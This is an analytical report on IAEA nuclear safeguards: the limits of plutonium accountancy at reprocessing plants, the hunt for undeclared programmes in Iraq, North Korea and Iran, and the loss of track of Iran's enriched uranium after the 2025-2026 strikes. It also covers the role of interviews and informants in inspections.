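Marvin Miller of MIT (not the Miller who studied nuclear power programmes) set out the general problem in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute. His example was a reprocessing plant planned at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, that would handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Using the same calculation as above, Miller found that a yearly balance there could reliably detect only losses above 246 kilograms. This is slightly less than the 263 kilograms given above, which implies that he assumed a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, another American advocacy group, revisited the argument in 2005.

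In the 1970s the IAEA's outside advisers recommended at least a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with less than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The agency acknowledged that it could not achieve this at large plants, and for a time it used a looser goal based on what instruments could detect. By 1991 it had dropped the looser goal from its criteria. Lyman suspects that the change hid an embarrassing figure rather than tightening the standard. Critics who think the significant quantities are set too high would say the gap between what the agency should detect and what it can detect is even wider.

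The IAEA's quantity goal concerns the inspection work needed to support a conclusion. FDD (2017), a think tank in Washington, records that in 2000 the agency fully met this goal at 93 per cent of the 58 facilities it evaluated that held unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. This high rate does not mean that measurements alone could have revealed the loss of 8 kilograms.

Lyman also argued that the public had grown used to false alarms at airports since the September 2001 attacks and would accept more of them in return for a better chance of detection. This is less persuasive for a factory, because operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the system off, as Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman himself later wrote.

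Rokkasho has still not opened, and was unfinished in September according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). In May 2026, Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counted 27 postponements. The government said then that the deadline was still the end of March 2027, but the local governor said the plant would definitely miss it. Under a January operating plan, summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would produce 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030. At the later rate, which is half of the plant's full capacity, an error of 1 per cent would put the smallest reliably detectable loss in a yearly balance at about 105 kilograms, or 13 significant quantities.

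### How the IAEA makes up the difference

Safeguards officials have not disputed the arithmetic. Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, calculated in 2009 that 1 per cent of the plant's yearly plutonium would be 80 kilograms. She wrote that the agency therefore needed "added assurance by additional measures". The IAEA argues that a diverter would have to defeat several kinds of check, including the yearly balance.

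Near-real-time accountancy is the method most like an ordinary material balance. The operator continually updates the accounts from instruments in the tanks and shares them with the IAEA, which can then close a balance far more often than once a year. Miller had recommended it too, and calculated that weekly balances could detect the abrupt loss of one significant quantity.

Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is behind heavy shielding, so anyone who wants to remove it has to take it out through an opening. If inspectors watch the openings with cameras and seal the tanks, they may notice a removal even when the amount is far too small to show up in the accounts.

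Design verification is meant to ensure that inspectors know about all the openings. During construction and afterwards, they compare the plant with the drawings the state has submitted and look for pipes or equipment the drawings do not show. At Rokkasho, specialists from several countries worked on the safeguards system while the plant was being designed and built.

Near-real-time accountancy had discouraging results in Britain. In 2001 staff of British Nuclear Fuels, which ran the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, and of Euratom, which inspected it, wrote that such a system was fully operational there. In 2005 the company discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for nine months, spilling 83 cubic meters of liquid that contained 19 tonnes of uranium and about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The company's safeguards department noticed the discrepancy before any safety alarm led staff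 to the leak, but only in March, and the company took another month to find the cause. It then explained that its accounts had never been designed to track material so quickly.

Kuperman and colleagues also object to the other measures. A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover. At Rokkasho, the IAEA has to share a laboratory with the operator, which creates an opportunity for tampering. They wrote in 2014 that the additional measures Johnson had called for were not yet in place.

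Under the IAEA's own rules, inspectors remeasure the material when a seal breaks or a camera fails. At a bulk-handling plant, this brings back the measurement error that the cameras were supposed to compensate for. The IAEA is surely right that several imperfect checks are harder to evade than one, but a camera has no standard error, so nobody can combine these checks into a detection probability as convincing as the one for 200 cans. The problem is confined to a few places. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium fuel plants operating worldwide, some of them in nuclear-weapon states. At the great majority of safeguarded sites, inspectors have less material to check or can count separate items.

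### Missing material without a suspect

None of the terms in the balance refers to a person or a motive. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, diversion includes removing material from peaceful use "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to show that missing plutonium went into a weapon. It also does not have to establish who took it. At Thorp, where a broken pipe was the cause, the accountants could tell that plutonium was missing without suspecting anyone.

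Governments find material accountancy easier to accept than an investigation of their citizens, because an inspector can ask to measure a tank again without implying suspicion of anyone, as a question about why a chemist changed jobs would. But a theft, a leak and a clerical error can all produce the same discrepancy in the accounts, and inspectors cannot tell which occurred until somebody finds the material.

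Intentions matter more when governments decide how seriously to take a discrepancy. In 2011 IAEA inspectors at a laboratory in Iran measured 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium than the operator had declared, about one five-hundredth of a significant quantity. The agency reported this to its Board and in early 2013 was still trying to resolve the part that remained unexplained. The 69-kilogram plutonium discrepancy at Tokai had become public only because an advocacy group disclosed it. Reporting practices had changed between the two cases, but other governments also trusted Japan.

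## What does counting declared material miss?

The discrepancies at Tokai and Thorp arose in plants that inspectors already knew about. A government with a second, secret set of plants could account accurately for the material in its declared plants and pass every inspection. The 1971 model agreement also covers undeclared material, but for twenty years the IAEA hardly used its right to look for such material. It changed its practice because of discoveries in Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

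### Iraq's second programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the reactors and their fuel. Some of the fuel was highly enriched uranium from France and the Soviet Union. None was ever missing. In 1990 a senior safeguards official called Iraq's cooperation exemplary, and inspectors accounted for all the fuel again that November, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

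The inspectors entered only the buildings that held declared material. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi engineers were developing calutrons, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons at Oak Ridge, but American officials later considered the machines so inefficient that they declassified much of the technology. By 1990 Iraq was installing them at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a second plant farther north. Iraqi scientists had also irradiated undeclared uranium in one of the reactors that inspectors visited, and separated a few grams of plutonium.

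Intelligence services had missed most of this too. When the American-led bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, the target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

After the war the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. A defector told American officials about the calutrons, and satellites photographed crews moving large pieces of equipment. In June 1991 an IAEA team went to a military site on this information, but Iraqi officials kept them out. The inspectors photographed trucks leaving with the equipment while soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July. Accountancy played almost no part in the discovery, because none of the declared fuel was missing.

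Iraq nearly diverted some of its declared material. In 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted that it had started a crash programme in 1990 to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded fuel and make a single weapon. It intended to do much of the work between two inspections, and the Gulf War interrupted the programme. Monthly inspections would have made that plan far riskier, but they would not have led inspectors to the undeclared enrichment plant at Tarmiya.

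### North Korea's 90 grams

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. Its first declaration listed about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly one per cent of a significant quantity. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at the Yongbyon nuclear centre.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant for traces. One plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate when a sample was last separated. The results suggested that the plant had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the declared plutonium, so there was probably more plutonium and more waste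 somewhere.

This was a success for measurement, because the agency's own laboratory work contradicted a closed and hostile state's declaration within months. But the samples could not show whether North Korea had left out grams or kilograms of plutonium. To find out, inspectors needed to examine two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste, one of which the North Koreans had covered with earth and planted with trees. The United States supplied satellite photographs, which the IAEA showed to its Board of Governors in February 1993. An Australian delegate had objected to this kind of evidence in 1970, but the Board now endorsed a request for a special inspection based partly on the photographs.

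North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the Board reported it to the Security Council. The following year its engineers unloaded the Yongbyon reactor without setting aside the fuel rods that inspectors wanted to measure. From those rods, inspectors could have worked out how long the fuel had been in the reactor and therefore how much plutonium earlier fuel might have yielded. An agreement with the United States froze the plants until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that no inspector had seen.

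### Iran's undeclared work

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Inspectors first saw Natanz in February 2003. Building it in secret did not in itself breach Iran's safeguards agreement, because Iran had not yet accepted the 1992 rule on early notification.

In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China and, in breach of its safeguards agreement, did not report it. This was less than a fifth of what the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. But Iran used some of it to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshops in Tehran, which helped it learn to run the machines it would later install by the thousand at Natanz.

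Iran at first denied having tested centrifuges with uranium. It did not let inspectors take samples at Kalaye until August 2003, by which time it had renovated the building. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, and in October Iran admitted the tests. It attributed the highly enriched particles to contamination on second-hand parts bought abroad. After Pakistan supplied parts for comparison, the IAEA concluded that the evidence mostly supported this explanation. The particles showed that Iran had lied about the tests but did not prove that it had produced highly enriched uranium.

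In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another site Iran had not declared, an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. From 2019 inspectors found uranium particles at three more, partly by following up documents Israel had taken from Tehran. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 for failing to explain undeclared material and activities, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records.

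### How the IAEA began to look for secret plants

The agency began to overhaul safeguards in 1993. Existing agreements already allowed some of the new measures, including environmental sampling, which became routine from 1996. An inspector wipes a wall or a machine with a cotton cloth, and laboratories in several countries examine the dust without knowing where it came from. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs only a few trillionths of a gram, but laboratories can still use its isotopes to determine how enriched the uranium is. Such particles are hard to clean up completely. In 2008 inspectors found uranium particles at a site in eastern Syria where Israel had bombed a building the year before, even though Syria had since cleared the ruins.

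Inspectors cannot tell from a particle how much material was present, and particles can travel on clothing or machinery, as they apparently did from Pakistan to Tehran. Inspectors also have to get close enough to take the sample. Collecting air, water and soil over a wider area might reduce that need, but under the Additional Protocol the agency needs the Board's approval first.

Other measures required new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant to provide. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes the protocol's aim as assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state with a protocol must report its uranium mines, factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts, and research on the fuel cycle, even when it involves no nuclear material. It must also describe every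 building on its nuclear sites, report exports of listed equipment, and outline its plans for the next ten years.

Inspectors can then ask for complementary access under the protocol, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a nuclear site they are already visiting. States may shield commercial secrets during these visits. Inspectors are not allowed to check every declaration mechanically and need a reason to go, such as an inconsistency or a question about undeclared material.

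These rules would have made it much harder for Iraq to hide its secret laboratories at Tuwaitha, which stood close to the reactors. They might not have exposed Tarmiya, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to look there. Such clues come mainly from what the agency calls state-level evaluation, in which analysts compare everything they have on a country, including declarations, inspection results, samples, satellite pictures, trade records, scientific publications and information from other governments. If a country reports no interest in enrichment but its companies are ordering equipment suited to it, the analysts ask for an explanation.

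From 2012, Russia and other governments complained that this method would let the agency treat countries differently based on intelligence from their rivals. The agency replied that it used objective, technical factors and reviewed outside information critically. The objection has some force, because a judgement about a whole country is harder to check than the weight of a can of plutonium. But outside information has been indispensable. A defector helped to expose Iraq's programme, and an exile group exposed Natanz. In North Korea, the agency's own samples gave it reason for suspicion, but it needed American photographs to decide where to look next.

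The additions widened the search considerably, but they are still mainly ways of finding material and plants:

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental samples | Particles of uranium or plutonium | Inspectors need access to the place or its surroundings |
| Satellite images | Buildings, digging, traffic and damage | Little evidence of work underground |
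| Trade records | Purchases of specialised equipment | Smuggled and home-made equipment |
| Additional Protocol | Mines, workshops, research sites and other buildings | States can decline to join |
| State-level evaluation | Contradictions between the other sources | Only as good as the information available |

The research declarations come closest to monitoring knowledge. A state has to report what the research is about and where it takes place, but the protocol does not require it to name the people doing the research. Analysts read scientific papers mainly for clues to what an institute is working on.

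In June 2026, Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna counted 140 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the latest being Guinea and Somalia (*IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*). IAEA figures from a year earlier include six more states with a protocol but no comprehensive agreement (the five nuclear-weapon states and India), which brings the total with a protocol to about 146. Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long declined to sign a protocol. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, and has applied it only for limited periods.

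### The last count in Iran

Iran most recently stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. According to the IAEA, it also stopped giving early notice of new plants that month, and it is the only state with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not follow the early-notice rule. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, so they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. But they kept visiting the declared enrichment plants, and their count of enriched uranium remained good.

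The agency estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's information and past operating records. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The stock was equal to as many as 10.6 significant quantities, which is why people commonly say Iran could make ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further. The stock made up less than 5 per cent of Iran's enriched uranium by weight.

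Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections on the first day of the bombing. By the end of the month, it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has never reported what happened to the uranium.

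The agency had lost continuity of knowledge because bombs had hit the places where much of the material had been, and nobody outside Iran could check the seals. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is still the best available estimate of the stock before the attacks, but the IAEA states that it can provide no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium.

In September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for new inspections. Two months later Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for reports on the uranium, and Iran declared the September agreement void the same day.

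By February 2026 the agency relied on commercial satellite images for clues about the stock. The images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20 and 60 per cent. Less than half a tonne of uranium is easy to move by lorry, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran answered that illegal attacks had made normal safeguards impracticable.

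### War again, and a plant nobody has visited

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Inspections stopped once more. According to The Jerusalem Post, the two countries have launched no major strikes on nuclear sites since 2025, but the war has damaged several of the sites. The IAEA identified damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy water plant and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station.

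In June an interim accord between Washington and Tehran seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. According to Yamaguchi and Gambrell (2026), in *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites*, it called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and Grossi said the agency would have to inspect to supervise this. Iranian officials said they had no plans to admit inspectors to the bombed sites. No inspections took place in the months before the Board met in September, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The Board then reported Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, fifteen months after finding it. It had repeatedly postponed this step to give Iran time to cooperate.

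Since the renewed war began, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in early June and again from 12 to 15 September. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the reactor there runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. The agency can therefore verify ordinary reactor fuel, but not the uranium that worries other governments most.

In a report sent to members on 13 November, the agency expressed increasing concern about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency has offered to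 examine the design at Iran's atomic energy headquarters in Tehran instead of at the site. A plant can therefore be declared and still be as unknown to inspectors as a secret one. Under the early notification rule, Iran would have had to report the Isfahan plant sooner.

The Board discussed the report the following week. On 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of stonewalling and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran blamed the attacks and continuing threats of more. It argued that the United States, as a Board member, would learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee the information "would not be used for further attacks" (quoted by The Jerusalem Post). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Talks to end the war were deadlocked.

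Iran's argument goes beyond governments' fear in the 1960s that inspectors would learn commercial secrets. An accurate account of where a country keeps its uranium is also a list of targets, and one of the countries that bombed Iran sits on the Board that receives the agency's reports. The concern is hard to dismiss, but Iran had restricted inspections long before it was bombed, and keeping inspectors out also protects anything it may have moved. In its November report, the agency said it could not conclude that there had been no diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency lacks the evidence to clear Iran, which is a weaker finding than an accusation.

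On the eve of the attacks, inspectors had verified 98 per cent of the estimated stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. They lost track of it because they could no longer reach it, and better scales or a stricter limit on measurement error would have made no difference. Inspectors need the state's consent and safe conditions to visit a site, and after June 2025 they had neither at the sites that mattered.

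### The uranium after the bombing

The attacks also tested whether destroying a nuclear programme makes the count matter less. They wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, and Israel killed some of its nuclear scientists. More than a year later, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) still reported warnings that Iran might have enough uranium enriched to 60 per cent for up to ten bombs after further processing. In their November 2026 statement, the four powers complained mainly about the lost stock.

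Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and by the time it has been enriched to 60 per cent, most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade is over. A government that still has this material does not have to rebuild everything it lost. It would still need working centrifuges and a place to run them, and the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Yamaguchi and Gambrell report that both Iran and the IAEA say enrichment has stopped, although the agency states in its formal reports that it cannot verify this.

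The plants still matter. In October 2026 the American vice-president, JD Vance, demanded a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). But a few hundred kilograms of uranium are harder to find than a bombed plant, which is visible from space. The uranium may be under rubble, in a tunnel or somewhere else.

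Some of Iran's uranium may now be harder for anyone to reach. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report that Iran had collapsed tunnels and mined the entrances to the stockpile. American intelligence sources thought this could help Tehran claim that it had no access to the uranium.

In June, Grossi said that if inspectors do return, they will first check whether the seals are intact and whether anything is missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). They could remeasure undamaged containers fairly easily, but they would have to estimate how much uranium the bombs had dispersed from broken containers into the rubble. An uncertainty of a tenth of the original stock in that estimate would be 44 kilograms, slightly more than a significant quantity.

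## When do nuclear inspectors turn to people?

If inspectors return to Iran's bombed sites, the Iranian staff who moved and stored the uranium could probably tell them things about it that no instrument can now measure. Inspectors have relied on such people before, especially in Iraq, where the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question anyone. In most countries, inspectors depend on the government's cooperation to interview people.

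### Questions at the plant

Inspectors talk to a plant's staff on ordinary visits because they need someone to explain an entry in the books, find a container or say why a tank reading changed. Under the 1971 model agreement, they can ask the operator to take an extra sample or repeat a measurement, but they cannot operate equipment or give staff orders. These conversations mostly concern the declared material. An inspector can ask a technician about last month's shipment, but cannot insist on meeting a physicist who left for a military institute ten years ago.

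Neither a comprehensive safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol sets out a right to interview anyone. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, points out in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008) that the protocol mentions persons only once. Under that provision, if the agency thinks research at some location may be connected with a nuclear site, the state should make every effort to identify the people doing it.

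The IAEA's Statute still contains an older right of access to people who deal with safeguarded material. Goldschmidt argues that no safeguards agreement can override this right, because the NPT requires these agreements to accord with the Statute. But he observes that IAEA officials have acted as if they lacked the authority to use it.

### Spokesmen in Baghdad

Security Council Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, removed the legal difficulty in Iraq. Jacques Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, asked in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) whether a verification body could dream of better conditions than unconditional access to any individual, document or technology, but added that the job was still far from easy.

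For four years, the Iraqi government mostly sent spokesmen to meet inspectors. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a recorded discussion among former IAEA officials, Baute recalled that Iraqi officials had briefed the spokesmen, who did not really understand the subject. Their answers created new inconsistencies, which both sides wasted time clearing up. One spokesman for the centrifuge programme, whom the inspectors rather liked, would sweat whenever he began giving the official account, and they teased him about putting his notes away.

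The inspectors had a centrifuge design from a German working with the Iraqis, but some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not make sense of its details. The Iraqis took two years to produce the man who could explain it, and he did so in five minutes. Another participant in the discussion thought access to the right people from the start would have cut four years of work on the centrifuge programme to four months. Baute agreed, though all these figures are round numbers given long afterwards.

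In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government tried to pre-empt what he might reveal by handing over documents and letting inspectors meet the staff who had done the work. Some of the programme's own reports were too optimistic. Engineers had assured their superiors that everything was under control, and inspectors learned how little some of them had understood only by talking to them. The inspectors had also refused to believe that two teams with related tasks had never worked together. When they sat both teams at one table, the members so obviously hated each other that Baute decided the story was true.

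Measurements could not have explained why those teams had kept apart. But by early 1994, well before the most useful interviews, the IAEA had removed all of Iraq's weapon-usable material from the country. It had also destroyed Al Atheer, the weapon development centre, in 1992, although Iraq did not admit the centre's purpose until 1995. The interviews therefore mainly helped inspectors reconstruct the programme's history and judge what Iraq could still do.

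### Fourteen private interviews out of 54

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under Resolution 1441. The resolution let them interview people inside or outside Iraq, without Iraqi officials present and on terms the inspectors set. The IAEA handled nuclear inspections, while the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

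IAEA inspectors in Iraq questioned many scientists, managers and technicians at work during unannounced visits, but private interviews were harder to get. In January 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, reported in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that the first three people they asked had refused. By mid-February the IAEA had held four interviews without an Iraqi observer, but each interviewee had taped the conversation, presumably to be able to prove to the government afterwards what they had said.

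Iraq had listed 430 key technical staff from its old nuclear programme and where they now worked. The IAEA interviewed 17 people, choosing both the people and the places, and two of them agreed to speak alone and without being taped. These figures come from the agency's closing report, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the war.

UNMOVIC would not accept taped interviews, according to Reuters (2003), and by 18 February it had held only three private ones. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that 38 people had received requests and ten had accepted, seven of them in the previous week (Acronym Institute, *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7*). When the inspectors withdrew on 18 March, the total was 14 out of 54, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Cooperation improved as an invasion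 approached, and few inspectorates can count on that kind of pressure.

John Scarlett, who chaired the committee that assessed intelligence for the British government, thought the interviews could expose gaps in Iraq's "cover story", according to the Iraq Inquiry. But the government worried that the inspectors lacked the skill to conduct them. Iraq had no revived nuclear programme to cover up, and interviews helped to establish that.

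American officials had cited Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence that it was building centrifuges. The Iraqis said the tubes were for rockets. Inspectors compared design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples of the tubes, and asked the staff involved why the specifications had changed over the years. In the IAEA's next *Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, on 7 March, ElBaradei explained that the engineers had copied a foreign rocket badly and kept adjusting the tolerances to make it work. He concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that there was no sign of a revived weapons programme. Baute noted in 2004 that the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion had found nothing to contradict this.

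The IAEA accepted interviews on poor terms because it could check the answers against other evidence. UNMOVIC had less evidence to check answers against, since Iraq claimed to have destroyed many chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping records. Blix still considered interviews useful, but told the Council in June that the regime had "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews" (Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*).

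### The trouble with witnesses

Before the 2002 inspections in Iraq began, Blix said that Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated quite a number of earlier interviewees, according to the Iraq Inquiry. ElBaradei thought interviews abroad might be the best way to let people speak freely. The IAEA had settled the arrangements for these interviews by the time it withdrew but never used them. Baute doubted that the interviews would have worked, because scientists would have left their families behind and been no freer to talk abroad.

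Baute's approach was to assume that an interviewee who repeated the official version was on duty, and never to call anyone a liar. He tried to learn which answers a person was comfortable giving and which officials had supplied. Telling them apart takes experience, and another inspector might reach a different conclusion from the same meeting.

A government can make a witness attend an interview, but the witness may still refuse to help, and not always because they have something to hide. Baute remembered asking to see one Iraqi who did not want to come. The Iraqi officials kept apologising, and when the meeting finally took place, the man berated Baute from beginning to end. Baute believed the anger was genuine.

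### "Access to individuals" in Iran

The IAEA had no mandate in Iran like the one Resolution 687 gave it in Iraq. In September 2005, after two and a half years of investigation, it reported to its Board that Iran should go beyond the formal requirements of its safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The agency wanted to visit military workshops, read purchase records and have "access to individuals", as Goldschmidt quotes the report. The Board repeated the request in February 2006. Later Security Council resolutions required Iran to take the steps the Board had asked for, but did not define "access to individuals".

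Inspectors particularly wanted to ask about the Physics Research Centre in Tehran, which had tried between 1989 and 1998 to buy equipment that could be useful for enriching uranium. In 2005 Iran would not let them interview two officials involved in the purchases, and by May 2008 they had still not seen one of the two. When they asked to meet the past and present heads of a uranium mining project at Gchine, Iran made only the present head available. He had taken over in 2002 and so had little first-hand knowledge of the earlier years. Iran also insisted on recording meetings itself and kept the tapes in the country, under IAEA seal.

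Goldschmidt thought there was very little value in interviews held months or years after the request, in a government office, in front of officials and sometimes through a local interpreter. He argued that proper interviews matter because much weapons research needs no nuclear material. Such research leaves no particles for inspectors to find, so they have to rely on documents, equipment and the people who did the work.

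In 2008 he proposed a set of temporary powers for such cases. The Security Council would agree in advance on what should happen whenever the IAEA reported a state in breach of its safeguards agreement:

1. At the agency's request, the Council would order the state to accept a temporary protocol. Inspectors could then interview people within 24 hours, at their workplace or another relevant location, record the conversation and bring their own interpreters.
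2. The director general would report within 60 days on whether the state was cooperating. If it was not, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and reprocessing.
3. If the state still refused, all other states would have to suspend military cooperation with it.

The powers would lapse once the Board confirmed that the outstanding questions were settled. The state would also have to name the people and organisations that had researched the nuclear fuel cycle since it joined the NPT. This is the closest a senior safeguards official has come to proposing the register of scientists that the American board imagined in 1946, though the requirement would apply to one state for a limited time.

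Goldschmidt wanted automatic consequences because governments under investigation hope that one of the five permanent members will veto any penalty. But his plan still required a new resolution at each step, and a permanent member that had accepted the principle could change its mind when an ally was involved. The Council has not adopted the plan. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes the powers inspectors had in Iraq as unlikely to serve as a model, because they followed a military defeat.

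In both Iraq and Iran, inspectors asked for special access to people only after they had grounds for suspicion. They therefore had particular questions to ask, and they could check the answers against documents and samples. A routine programme of interviews in every country would have neither advantage, and it would be large. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes an inspector's estimate that Iraq's nuclear programme alone had employed about 7,000 scientists. Interviews work best when a government wants inspectors to believe it, as in South Africa and Libya, which admitted to past programmes and invited inspectors to verify their accounts.

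### Tips that need checking

Informants have often told inspectors where to look, as the defector did in Iraq in 1991 and the exile group did with Natanz. Their information becomes much more useful once somebody visits the place. In May 2003 the IAEA asked Iran about two sites near Hashtgerd, west of Tehran, that had appeared in public reports. Iran let inspectors visit that August and take samples in October. One of the sites, Lashkar Ab'ad, had indeed been a pilot plant for enriching uranium with lasers. But Iran had dismantled the equipment and moved it elsewhere in May, so much of the evidence was gone by the time inspectors arrived.

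A correct tip can still be hard to interpret. In January 2003, inspectors in Iraq followed an intelligence agency's lead to a private house and found a large stash of documents, some about laser enrichment before 1991. Intelligence agencies had suggested that Iraq was hiding its archives in homes and farmhouses, but inspectors never found another stash. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix said the find might have been part of such a scheme, or one scientist might simply have taken papers home.

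Other information was false. Several governments gave the IAEA documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, but the agency compared their form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger and concluded that they were not authentic. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist who defected to the United States, wrote a report on Iraq's efforts to collect nuclear information there. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons* calls much of it relevant but deficient in several ways, and says he did not resolve inconsistencies in his interviews.

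Baute thought that the four years without inspections made this problem worse, because anyone could embellish or invent a story and nobody could check it on site. The American reward for information about Iran's nuclear programme has the same problem. It may bring in somebody who knows where the uranium is, but it also gives people a reason to make things up while inspectors cannot visit most of the sites. When Iran complained about the offer, it also stressed that the IAEA must keep its information confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it* (2026).

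### Paying weapon scientists to stay at home

Governments have tried to control expertise more directly through programmes outside safeguards. When the Soviet Union broke up, Western officials feared that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In November 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Kyiv. Both centres paid scientists to do civilian research at their own institutes. By the Moscow centre's count, more than 70,000 people took part in its work over two decades.

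The best evidence that Western grants helped comes from a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria, and those with grants were less willing to go. But the survey recorded only what scientists said they might do, and few of them had an offer. Scientists who won grants may also have differed from the others to begin with.

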